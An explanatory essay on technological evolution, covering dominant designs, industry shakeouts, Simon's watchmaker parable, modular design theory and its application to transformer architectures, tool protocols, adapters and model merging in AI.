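A breakthrough affects established firms differently depending on whether they can still use what they know. Tushman and Anderson called it competence-enhancing if it builds on existing skills, and competence-destroying if it makes them worthless. In Nelson and Winter's terms, a firm's routines gain value in the first case and lose it in the second.

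Their 1986 study covered airlines, cement and minicomputers. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they expected fewer new firms to enter an industry after a competence-enhancing breakthrough and more after a competence-destroying one. The data supported this, although the airlines had no competence-destroying breakthroughs. In 1990 they found that the type of breakthrough also affected how long the ferment lasted and which firms introduced the standard. They had expected that when a breakthrough made old skills useless, the ferment would last longer and newcomers would be more successful, since nobody would have much experience to narrow the choice of designs.

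American television manufacturing shows how skills can carry over from one industry to another. There were 265 radio producers when the television industry began. Klepper reports in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* that the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to start making televisions. Size and experience also helped those that entered to last longer.

Breakthroughs that displace established firms seem to be rare. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Ken Simons*, a profile of the economist Kenneth Simons, describes how he searched American data, adding up to thousands of years of industry history, for waves of new firms followed by a rise in the rate at which older ones closed. He found at most a few cases. His method would miss an industry in which a single newcomer or foreign competitors displaced the established firms. He also thinks such displacement happens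 more often between industries than within them, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

Mastering a new technology doesn't guarantee survival either. The traditional makers of light bulbs all anticipated LEDs and became leading manufacturers of LED bulbs, but competition was so fierce that the owners of all the leading firms eventually sold their businesses. Someone who knew only that these firms had left the business might wrongly conclude that their skills had become worthless, so researchers need to classify a breakthrough before they look at which firms survived it.

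### From new products to better production

William Abernathy and James Utterback argued in the 1970s that an industry's innovation shifts from products to production processes. While designs are changing, a manufacturer has little reason to buy a machine that makes only one part, because next year's model may not use that part. Once the design settles, specialised machines pay off and firms compete more on cost. The usual example is Ford's Model T. Its design changed little while Ford transformed how it made the car.

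The evidence for this shift is mixed. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) examined four American industries in which most producers eventually disappeared. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, product innovation in cars and tyres began to decline at about the same time as the number of firms, while process innovation rose for many years. In televisions and penicillin, however, product innovation increased after the number of firms began to fall, and process innovation was greatest at the start.

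In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi offered a broader explanation of why technologies keep improving in the same direction. He borrowed the idea of a paradigm from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A technological paradigm is a shared view of which problems matter, which scientific principles apply and what a good solution looks like. Dosi called the path of improvement within a paradigm a trajectory. Chip makers, for example, spent decades fitting more and smaller transistors onto silicon.

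A paradigm restricts variation before the market selects anything, because engineers don't try designs that they consider irrelevant. A design's success therefore shows only that it beat the alternatives people took seriously. This restriction resembles the constraint on variation that supporters of orthogenesis believed in.

### Why most firms disappear

By Klepper's count, the number of American car makers fell from a peak of 272 to 9, tyre makers from 278 to 43 and television makers from 105 to 21. Economists call this a shakeout. Utterback and Fernando Suárez argued in 1993 that dominant designs cause shakeouts. They asked why some firms die while others survive, according to AcaWiki's *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*. In their account, firms that are slow to adopt the winning design fail, and the move to specialised production then favours a few large firms. Boyan Jovanovic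 and Glenn MacDonald instead attributed shakeouts to a single major innovation that most firms can't match.

Steven Klepper's explanation relies on firm size and needs neither a dominant design nor a major innovation. A firm that produces more gains more from any reduction in its unit cost. Suppose a new method costs 1 million to develop and saves 1 on each unit. A firm making 3 million units gains 2 million, while a firm making 500,000 would lose 500,000 and so doesn't try. The larger firm can then cut its price and grow, which makes the next improvement more valuable to it. Eventually newcomers can't make money even with good ideas, and smaller firms gradually leave.

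This explanation predicts that early entrants will dominate, and they did. Of the 105 firms that started making tyres between 1901 and 1911, 11 became industry leaders, but only 5 of the 406 that started between 1912 and 1925 did. In television, 7 of the first 72 entrants became leaders, compared with 1 of the next 84. Leading firms also produced nearly all the major innovations, including about 22 of 24 in television. But firms that enter early may also be better prepared, as the radio producers were, so entry dates alone don't prove that size was the cause.

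The timing of closures also counts against the idea that some event drives firms out of business. Klepper and Simons found that closures continued throughout an industry's history and were not systematically more frequent during the shakeout. Instead, new firms stopped entering. Suppose an industry has 200 firms and 15 per cent close each year, so 30 close in the first year. If 40 new firms start that year, the total grows to 210. If only 5 start each year, the total falls to about 107 in five years, even though the closure rate has not changed.

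Klepper and Simons also doubted that the supposed dominant designs had mattered much. Firms were improving their production methods well before those designs appeared. Because products have many features, one can nearly always find a feature that became standard at about the time the number of firms began to fall. Particular innovations may still have contributed to shakeouts. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, link the tyre shakeout to the cord tyre, which opened a new part of the market.

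Klepper and Simons chose these four industries because they were extreme cases, in which the causes of shakeouts might stand out. Their results are evidence that dominant designs don't trigger shakeouts, but they leave open whether such designs exist. Klepper himself advises firms to make their product a "dominant design".

In the replicator equation, selection makes a firm with better routines grow faster whatever its size, but in Klepper's model a firm's fitness rises with its output. An early lead can therefore outweigh a better idea that comes later. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues' finding that large firms do most of the learning is consistent with this.

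### What exactly became dominant?

Anderson and Tushman's rule identifies a dominant design only in retrospect, so it is little use to a manager who has to choose a design now. It is also unclear how much detail the definition of a design should include. Nearly all cars since the 1920s have had four wheels and an engine, but their gearboxes, brakes and bodies have varied, so whether the car has a dominant design depends on whether the definition includes those parts.

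In 2006, Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken proposed a solution that treats a product as a hierarchy of systems, subsystems and components, any of which may have its own dominant design. A core component affects many of the product's functions, while a peripheral one affects few. An aircraft's engine affects its speed, range, noise and weight, so replacing it means reworking much of the plane, whereas a new seat cover requires almost no other changes. A dominant design exists when the core components have stabilised, even if firms keep changing the peripheral ones.

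This makes disagreements easier to settle, because researchers have to name the level they mean and can check which parts affect which functions. They still need hindsight, since a core that has been stable for five years may change in the sixth.

Some industries may never converge on a dominant design. Klepper calls lasers the "exception that proves the rule" about shakeouts. A laser for eye surgery and a laser for cutting steel need different designs, so a large producer of one kind has less of an advantage in making the other. A dominant design is more likely where most customers want roughly the same thing.

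### Whether the best design wins

A design can win because many people already use it. Suppose buyers rate one video format at 10 for quality and a rival at 12, and add a point for every 10 per cent of users a format has, because a format with more users has more films to rent. If the worse format has 70 per cent of users, it scores 17 and the better one 15, so new buyers choose the worse one and increase its lead. With these numbers, the worse format wins once its share passes 60 per cent, and it may have gained that share only because it reached the shops first.

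Governments can also help a design become dominant. The economic historian Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power partly because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines. By the time utilities were buying reactors, engineers had far more experience with light-water reactors than with competing designs.

It is hard to prove that such a winner was inferior. Nobody spent decades improving the losing reactors, so nobody knows how good they could have become. The finding that dominant designs lag behind the technical frontier doesn't prove they are inferior either. A slower minicomputer may be cheaper, more reliable or easier to program, and buyers may be right to prefer it.

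Such cases still meet Lewontin's conditions, but they are less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because a format's share of users is a feature of its surroundings, not of the format itself. Selection then favours whatever fits the equipment, skills and habits people already have. A Darwinian account can include these cases, but a design's survival doesn't show that it would have won from an equal start.

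### Is the transformer a dominant design?

An AI model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use its weights. Google researchers introduced the transformer architecture in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and kept a running summary of fixed size. In a transformer, a calculation called attention lets each token draw directly on other tokens. During training, the model can process a whole text at once, which suits the graphics chips that AI developers use.

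A period of ferment followed the original transformer, which had an encoder to read a sentence and a decoder to write its translation. Google's BERT kept only the encoder, OpenAI's GPT models kept only the decoder, and Google's T5 kept both. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the decoder-only version became standard for large models that write text. As in cement and glass, the breakthrough itself did not become the dominant design. Developers also changed how the model represents word order and how it keeps its calculations stable.

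Nearly every large language model released from 2020 to 2024 was a transformer, so by number of releases the architecture passed the four-year test for a dominant design. Shares of use are harder to establish, because the makers of leading closed models publish little about their architecture. The result also depends on whether transformers are counted together or by version. Small encoder models were still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2025, so the decoder-only version dominated text generation but not every use of language models.

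Changes inside the architecture make its boundaries less clear. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel components. This saves computation but leaves attention unchanged. Some developers have replaced much of the attention, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. If each token attends to itself and everything before it, 1,000 tokens require about 500,000 comparisons and 2,000 tokens about 2 million.

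Hybrid models mix attention with lighter layers, which need less computation and, like recurrent networks, keep a summary of fixed size. IBM's hybrid Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, have nine layers of a type called Mamba for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month earlier, uses attention in one of every four layers, and Alibaba kept this mix in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid, M1, but returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers said the lighter layers had done worse on multi-step reasoning and that the software for running them was less mature.

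MiniMax's second reason is a small example of lock-in. Programmers have spent years making attention run fast on existing chips, so a new architecture has to compete with that work as well as with the transformer. The first reason concerns the design itself, so lock-in alone does not explain why the transformer has lasted.

Attention is a core component by Murmann and Frenken's test, since it affects a model's speed, memory use and ability to find details in a long text. Hybrids, which combine attention with other kinds of layers, may be the start of a new era of ferment if the core is defined as attention in every layer, but they are variants of the dominant design if some attention is enough. The broader definition seems more reasonable for now, because hybrid developers have kept some attention layers and purely non-transformer language models remain uncommon. Even models that write many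 tokens at once, rather than one at a time, usually use a transformer.

Research on efficiency gives some support to the claim that breakthroughs produce most progress. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements in small models and searched the literature for others. Together, these improvements explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows as developers use more computation. The result relies on extrapolating from small experiments to very large models.

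It also stops in 2023. Developers have since made models much better at mathematics and programming by training them to work through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek did this with R1, which has the same architecture as its earlier model V3. Abernathy and Utterback would probably call a new training method process innovation. In a car factory, a better process mainly makes the same car cheaper, but this new training method changed what the product could do. Language models could therefore have a dominant architecture while their training methods are still in an era of ferment.

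## Modular design and the capacity to evolve

Developers have changed how they train language models while keeping the transformer architecture. A system is easier to improve if people can change one part without changing the rest, because an improvement to that part doesn't have to wait for improvements everywhere else. Evolvability is how easily a system yields changes that improve it. Engineers often try to achieve it with modules, which are parts they can change separately as long as they keep to agreed interfaces. A light bulb is a module of a lamp, and its screw thread is the interface, so lamps older than LEDs can use LED bulbs.

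### The two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes the classic argument for building in parts through a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the subassembly he was putting together.

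Herbert Simon supposed that the phone rings during one step in a hundred, and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. The true figure is about half that, according to Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for computing students at MIT. To add the last part of an assembly, a watchmaker needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try he has to put together all the earlier parts. Working up from a single part gives

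Sₖ = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1)/p

- Sₖ is the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of k parts.
- p is the chance that the phone rings during a step.

Tempus takes 2,316,257 steps to finish his single assembly of 1,000 parts. Hora takes about 10.57 steps to finish an assembly of ten parts, and he needs 111 of them (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself), or 1,174 steps in all. Tempus therefore takes about 1,973 times as long. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten steps each, but Simon counted every attempt as five steps, the average number lost when the phone rings.

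Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If it rings during one step in a thousand, Tempus needs 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116, so Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long. If it never rings, Hora is slower, because his method takes 1,110 steps instead of 1,000.

Simon concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms exist along the way. Arthur and Polak's simulated circuits fit this, since the computer stopped finding more complex adders once the full adder no longer met a need. But the watchmakers in Simon's parable assemble a known design without improving it. To improve it, they would also need to be able to change one subassembly without spoiling the others. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them.

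### Visible rules and hidden modules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed this idea into a theory of design in *Design Rules* (2000). The architects of a modular system first fix its design rules, such as a plug's shape and voltage. Everyone who designs a module can see these rules. Each other decision is hidden inside a single module and doesn't affect the rest. *The evolutionary advantage of modular architectures* distinguishes modular systems, whose modules depend on one another only through interface standards, from fully decomposable ones, whose parts don't depend on one another at all.

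In Baldwin and Clark (2006), *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, the two give three purposes of modularity: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future. Their book describes six changes, or operators, that a modular design permits:

- **Splitting** divides a design into modules.
- **Substituting** replaces a module with a better one.
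- **Augmenting** adds a module, as VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, did for personal computers.
- **Excluding** leaves a module out, for instance to sell a basic machine that customers can extend later.
- **Inverting** takes a function that several modules perform separately and turns it into one shared module.
- **Porting** makes a module work in another system, as programmers did with the Unix operating system.

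In evolutionary terms, substituting is selection among versions of a module, and porting is a kind of horizontal transfer. Baldwin later decided that designers plan changes to several parts together rather than in these single steps, because one change may be worthless without another.

The main benefit of modules is that designers can keep their successes and discard their failures separately. Suppose a product has two parts, and a new version of either part is equally likely to add 10 to the product's value or to subtract 10. If designers have to redesign both parts together, they have a one-in-four chance of gaining 20. Otherwise the changes cancel out or make things worse, and they gain nothing by giving up the old product. The average gain is 5. If the parts are modules, each yields an average gain of 5 by itself, for a total of 10. Further trials raise both averages:

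| Trials | Gain from redesigning both parts together | Gain from redesigning each part separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 15 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 17.5 |

Trying out each part separately is worth more because designers can combine the best version of each, even if one came from their first attempt and the other from their third. If they redesign everything together, both parts have to turn out well in the same attempt.

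If each new version of a part costs 2 to develop, the best plan for the modular product is two trials of each part, for a gain of 15 at a cost of 8. The best plan for the other product is a single trial, for a gain of 5 at a cost of 4. The net gain is therefore 7 for the modular product and 1 for the other, so the modular product's makers should be willing to spend up to 6 on dividing the design and agreeing on an interface.

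In finance, an option is the right to take a gain without having to accept a loss. According to *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), a module's option value depends on how widely new versions vary in quality, how much each trial costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. Replacing a highly visible module is expensive because other modules have to change with it.

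In a thought experiment in *Design Rules*, a modular computer system was worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable one without modules. Managers who wanted to repeat the calculation for their own products had no way of knowing how widely untried versions would vary in value, and Baldwin eventually concluded that nobody could estimate this variation. The theory is therefore better for explaining why modules are valuable than for calculating their value in a particular case.

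### IBM's System/360

The book's main historical case is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. IBM had previously sold several incompatible lines, so customers who moved to a bigger machine often had to rewrite their programs. All the System/360 processors could run the same programs, and they connected to disk drives and other devices in a standard way.

Other companies soon found that they could, without IBM's permission, make devices that plugged into its machines. Baldwin and Clark counted 12 new branches of the computer industry between 1965 and 1975. More than 200 new firms had entered by 1980, and 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems. That year, the combined market value of the specialised firms overtook IBM's.

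Modularity let the market select individual components as well as whole computers. A firm with a better disk drive no longer had to build an entire computer around it, and a customer could reject IBM's drive while keeping its processor. But the evidence that modularity broke up the industry comes from a single case, as Baldwin has acknowledged, and cheaper electronics would probably have attracted new firms anyway. Lyra Colfer and Baldwin later reviewed 142 cases and found that organisational boundaries matched module boundaries in about two thirds of them.

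### Measuring dependence in software

To find out how modular a design is, researchers draw up a design structure matrix. They list the components down the side and across the top of a table, then mark a cell if the component in that row depends on the one in that column:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | × | | |
| **B** | | | × | |
| **C** | | | | |
| **D** | | | | |

A depends on B, which depends on C, so a change to C can affect B directly and A indirectly. The propagation cost is the share of the table's cells that would be full if researchers also marked these indirect links and counted each component as depending on itself. Changes to A, B or C can affect A, changes to B or C can affect B, and C and D are each affected only by changes to themselves. That fills 7 of the 16 cells, or 44 per cent. If B no longer depended on C, the figure would fall to 5 of 16, or 31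 per cent.

Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Baldwin applied this method to two large programs in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). Volunteers around the world had written Linux, while the company Netscape had written the web browser it released as Mozilla in 1998. A change to a typical file could affect about 17 per cent of the files in Mozilla, compared with about 6 per cent in a version of Linux of similar size. Scattered volunteers may need a modular design more than colleagues in the same building do. But Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and within months that share had fallen below 3 per cent, lower than in Linux, so the way people organise their work doesn't fix how modular their product can be.

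This comparison doesn't show whether modular software evolves more easily. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) studied that question in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* by following a commercial program through six major versions over 15 years. Components with many links to others were more likely to survive into the next version, and more likely to need surprise changes unrelated to new features. The components that programmers added were more modular than the existing ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that tightly linked parts are hard to extend. New components may also have fewer links because nobody has had time to build on them.

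Programmers kept the tightly linked components partly because removing them would have meant changing so much else. A component's long survival under selection may therefore reflect how hard it is to remove rather than how well it works, much as a video format can survive because people already own the tapes.

Other cases suggest what firms gain by reducing such links. In *Analyzing the evolution of large-scale software systems using design structure matrices*, LaMantia, Cai and colleagues describe a program whose modules could evolve at different speeds after its developers separated them. In another case, a module had become a risk, and the firm replaced it without substantially changing the rest of its product.

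### When dividing a design makes it worse

Intel's engineers learned how hard it is to choose modules when they designed the Itanium chip. As Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) recount in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, a team of up to 500 people split into groups that each designed one module. When they put the modules together in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers who sped up slow signals in one module disrupted the timing in others, and hundreds of colleagues had to rework their designs.

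Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal used simulations to study such mistakes. Each simulated design consisted of yes-or-no decisions, 30 in the basic version. The decisions fell into natural groups, with strong links inside each group and a few weak ones between groups. Designers had to guess which decisions belonged to which group. In every period, each team considered reversing one of its decisions and did so if that would improve its own module.

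In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, teams with too few modules searched slowly and sometimes settled on a poor design. With too many modules, closely related decisions ended up with different teams, who kept undoing the benefit of each other's changes. For example, if one team uses metric bolts and another uses imperial, and both switch overnight to match the other, the bolts still don't match the next day. In the extreme case, the simulated designs stopped improving. A little of this disturbance helped because it pushed teams out of mediocre designs, but on balance it was safer to have too few modules than too many.

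They also let firms copy modules from one another, this time with the module boundaries in the right places. In a group of ten firms, copying from those that performed well overall helped little, because the firms soon became alike. Performance rose much faster when a firm could compare individual modules and copy the better one. Most of the later gains then came from small changes by the firm's own teams. Nelson doubted that real firms can judge their practices so easily.

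Physics can also limit the choice of modules. Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that designers are much freer to divide up systems that use little power, such as computer chips, than mechanical products that use a lot. Parts that carry a lot of power also pass heat and vibration to their neighbours, regardless of the agreed interface.

Some interdependence may be useful. In 2001, Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson studied about 17,000 US patents granted in 1990. They estimated the interdependence of an invention's components from how easily earlier inventors had combined those kinds of component with others. Patents with moderate interdependence received the most citations from later patents. Components that hardly affect one another are easy to combine but rarely produce anything surprising, while very interdependent ones are hard to make work together. However, citations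 show which inventions later inventors built on, not which ones worked best.

Interdependence also slows the long run of small improvements that makes a product cheaper. James McNerney and colleagues modelled this in 2011. In their model, engineers pick a component at random, redesign it together with everything that depends on it, and keep the result if it costs less. Suppose new components cost a random amount between 0 and 1, and the current ones cost 0.1 each. A component that engineers can redesign alone improves in one attempt out of ten. If they have to redesign three together, the total falls in only about one attempt out of 220. Over many attempts, cost falls in proportion to

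t^(−1/(γd))

- t is the number of attempts so far.
- d is the number of components that have to change together.
- γ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

If γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost when d is 1, but reduces it by only 21 per cent when d is 3. This is compatible with Fleming and Sorenson's finding, because closely linked parts may let inventors achieve things they couldn't with separate parts and still make the product slow to improve.

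### Planning for what nobody can foresee

IBM's engineers planned the framework in which other firms' disk drives later competed, but they didn't know which drives would win. In the example of the two-part product, a designer who knew the results in advance would build only the successful versions and gain nothing from a second trial. Modules are valuable because designers can foresee how parts will fit together better than they can foresee which parts will be good. In this case, foresight created the conditions for selection by making trials cheap and letting people judge each part separately.

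Design rules often come from trial and error. Ethiraj and Levinthal point out that no practical method is sure to find the best way of dividing a large design, and they assume that good divisions come from evolution rather than foresight. Computer networks, for example, started with a flat list of names, which engineers divided into levels only later. The people in charge of names ending in "edu" could then let MIT choose its own names. Saltzer notes that this hierarchy exists to delegate decisions and has nothing to do with interrupted work, which was Simon's reason for expecting a hierarchy.

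Mozilla is a better example of foresight replacing selection. Its developers saw that their design was hard to change and fixed it in one planned effort, without testing a population of rival browsers.

### Parts that developers can add to a trained model

Developers don't specify modules within a typical language model's weights. Training adjusts the weights together, and a single weight can affect many answers. Developers can still add abilities to a model and later remove them.

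Tools are the clearest case of modular design in AI. A model that uses a calculator sends it a sum as text and gets a number back, so a developer can replace the calculator without retraining the model. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in 2024, sets common rules for such connections, which are design rules in Baldwin and Clark's sense. Tools that follow the protocol can work with models from different companies.

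A developer can train one adapter for legal questions and another for medical ones, then swap them without changing the base model. But each adapter fits the weights of one particular base model, so it usually becomes useless when the developer switches to a newer one. IBM's customers, by contrast, could change their processor and keep their disk drives. In Baldwin and Clark's terms, the base model is a highly visible module, so replacing it means redoing the work that depends on it.

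Merging combines skills almost as if they were separate parts, although nobody has marked where one skill ends and another begins. In work published in 2025, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. The merged model solved 52 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best of the three original models solved 30 per cent. The same year, the Canadian company Cohere released Command A, built partly by training specialist models separately and then merging them. This let its teams work in parallel, which Baldwin and Clark give as one purpose of modularity.

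### Why merging usually needs a common ancestor

All three of Sakana's parent models descended from Mistral 7B. Averaging the weights of two models makes sense only if each weight has a similar function in both. Two models trained from scratch seldom meet this condition, even if they behave alike.

A neural network computes through many intermediate units whose order is arbitrary. Suppose that in one image-recognition network, unit 1 responds to edges and unit 2 to colours, while in another the order is reversed. Averaging the two networks produces two identical units, each responding half to edges and half to colours, so the merged network can't distinguish edges from colours. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with their units in the same order and usually keep it.

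Researchers can sometimes solve the problem by matching the units before averaging. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested this on small image classifiers trained from different random starting points. Merging two classifiers that had learned the same task raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points without matching, but by only 0.1 with it. Matching requires both models to have the same architecture and is much harder for large language models, so developers mostly merge related models.

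### Retraining as asexual reproduction, merging as sexual

Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, compares retraining a model on one parent's output to asexual reproduction, and merging models to sexual reproduction. He tested the comparison with simulations, small networks and language models.

Asexual lineages lose rare traits by chance. Similarly, when each generation of a model is trained on a limited sample of its parent's output, the sample may leave out rare knowledge, which later generations can't recover from their parents. Gilestro trained a network to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new network only on the previous one's drawings. After 15 generations, only one kind was left. When about 10 per cent of each generation's examples were real digits, all 30 kinds survived.

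In biology, immigrants can restore lost variety, and real data do the same here. As long as real examples are a small minority, the share of the original diversity that a simulated lineage keeps is

2m/(2m + 1)

where m is the number of real examples per generation. One example preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, however large the rest of the training set is. This average hides the rarest knowledge. A fact that appears in one real example out of 10,000 has only a 63 per cent chance of turning up among 10,000 new ones. The digit-drawing network also needed about twice as much real data as the formula suggests, because it favoured common digits even more than its training examples did.

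Sexual reproduction can bring together useful traits that arose in different parents. To test this, Gilestro trained three adapters on a shared base model, each for a different kind of puzzle, and merged them. The merged models answered more questions correctly overall than the best specialist:

| Base model | Best specialist | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 59% | 65% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 61% | 66% |
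| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 81% | 87% |

On harder puzzles, averaging the specialists weakened each skill. The merged 7-billion-weight model scored 41 per cent, the same as the best specialist, while separate specialists scored 50 per cent when each question was sent to the right one. Averaging resembles blending inheritance, which biologists believed in before they knew about genes and in which a rare advantage is halved at every cross. Separate specialists are modules, and they do better when a task needs a skill at full strength.

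Training specialist models for longer on unrelated tasks didn't stop them from merging, though Gilestro had expected that models, like species, might eventually become unable to combine. In one test, longer training improved the merged model's accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent. Merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, such as answering the same kind of question with "yes" or "no" in one model and "1" or "2" in the other. A convention works like an interface that both parents must share. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the parents' rate of disagreement before merging had a correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost in the merge. The distance between their weights had no detectable correlation with that loss.

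Other researchers have found that longer specialist training does make merging by simple averaging less effective, so this result may not hold for other models and methods. The language-model experiments used small adapters on a frozen base model, and most comparisons had only three to five training runs.

The analogy held less well over several generations. Gilestro started three lineages from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and taught each lineage the same six skills in a different order, one per generation. Lineages that had to merge with another lineage every generation fell to 27 per cent accuracy. Merging each lineage with its own ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66 per cent, since the ancestor shared all its conventions. Lineages that merged only when it improved their score learned faster at first but finished at 79 per cent, level with those that never merged.

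Population genetics suggested that lineages would refuse to merge once their partners had no new skills. Refusals did become more common, but they increased with the number of generations rather than depending on their partners' skills. Replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after every generation didn't make the early lead last. A single model that learned all six skills without partners reached 80 per cent, so the limit was probably how much one adapter could hold.
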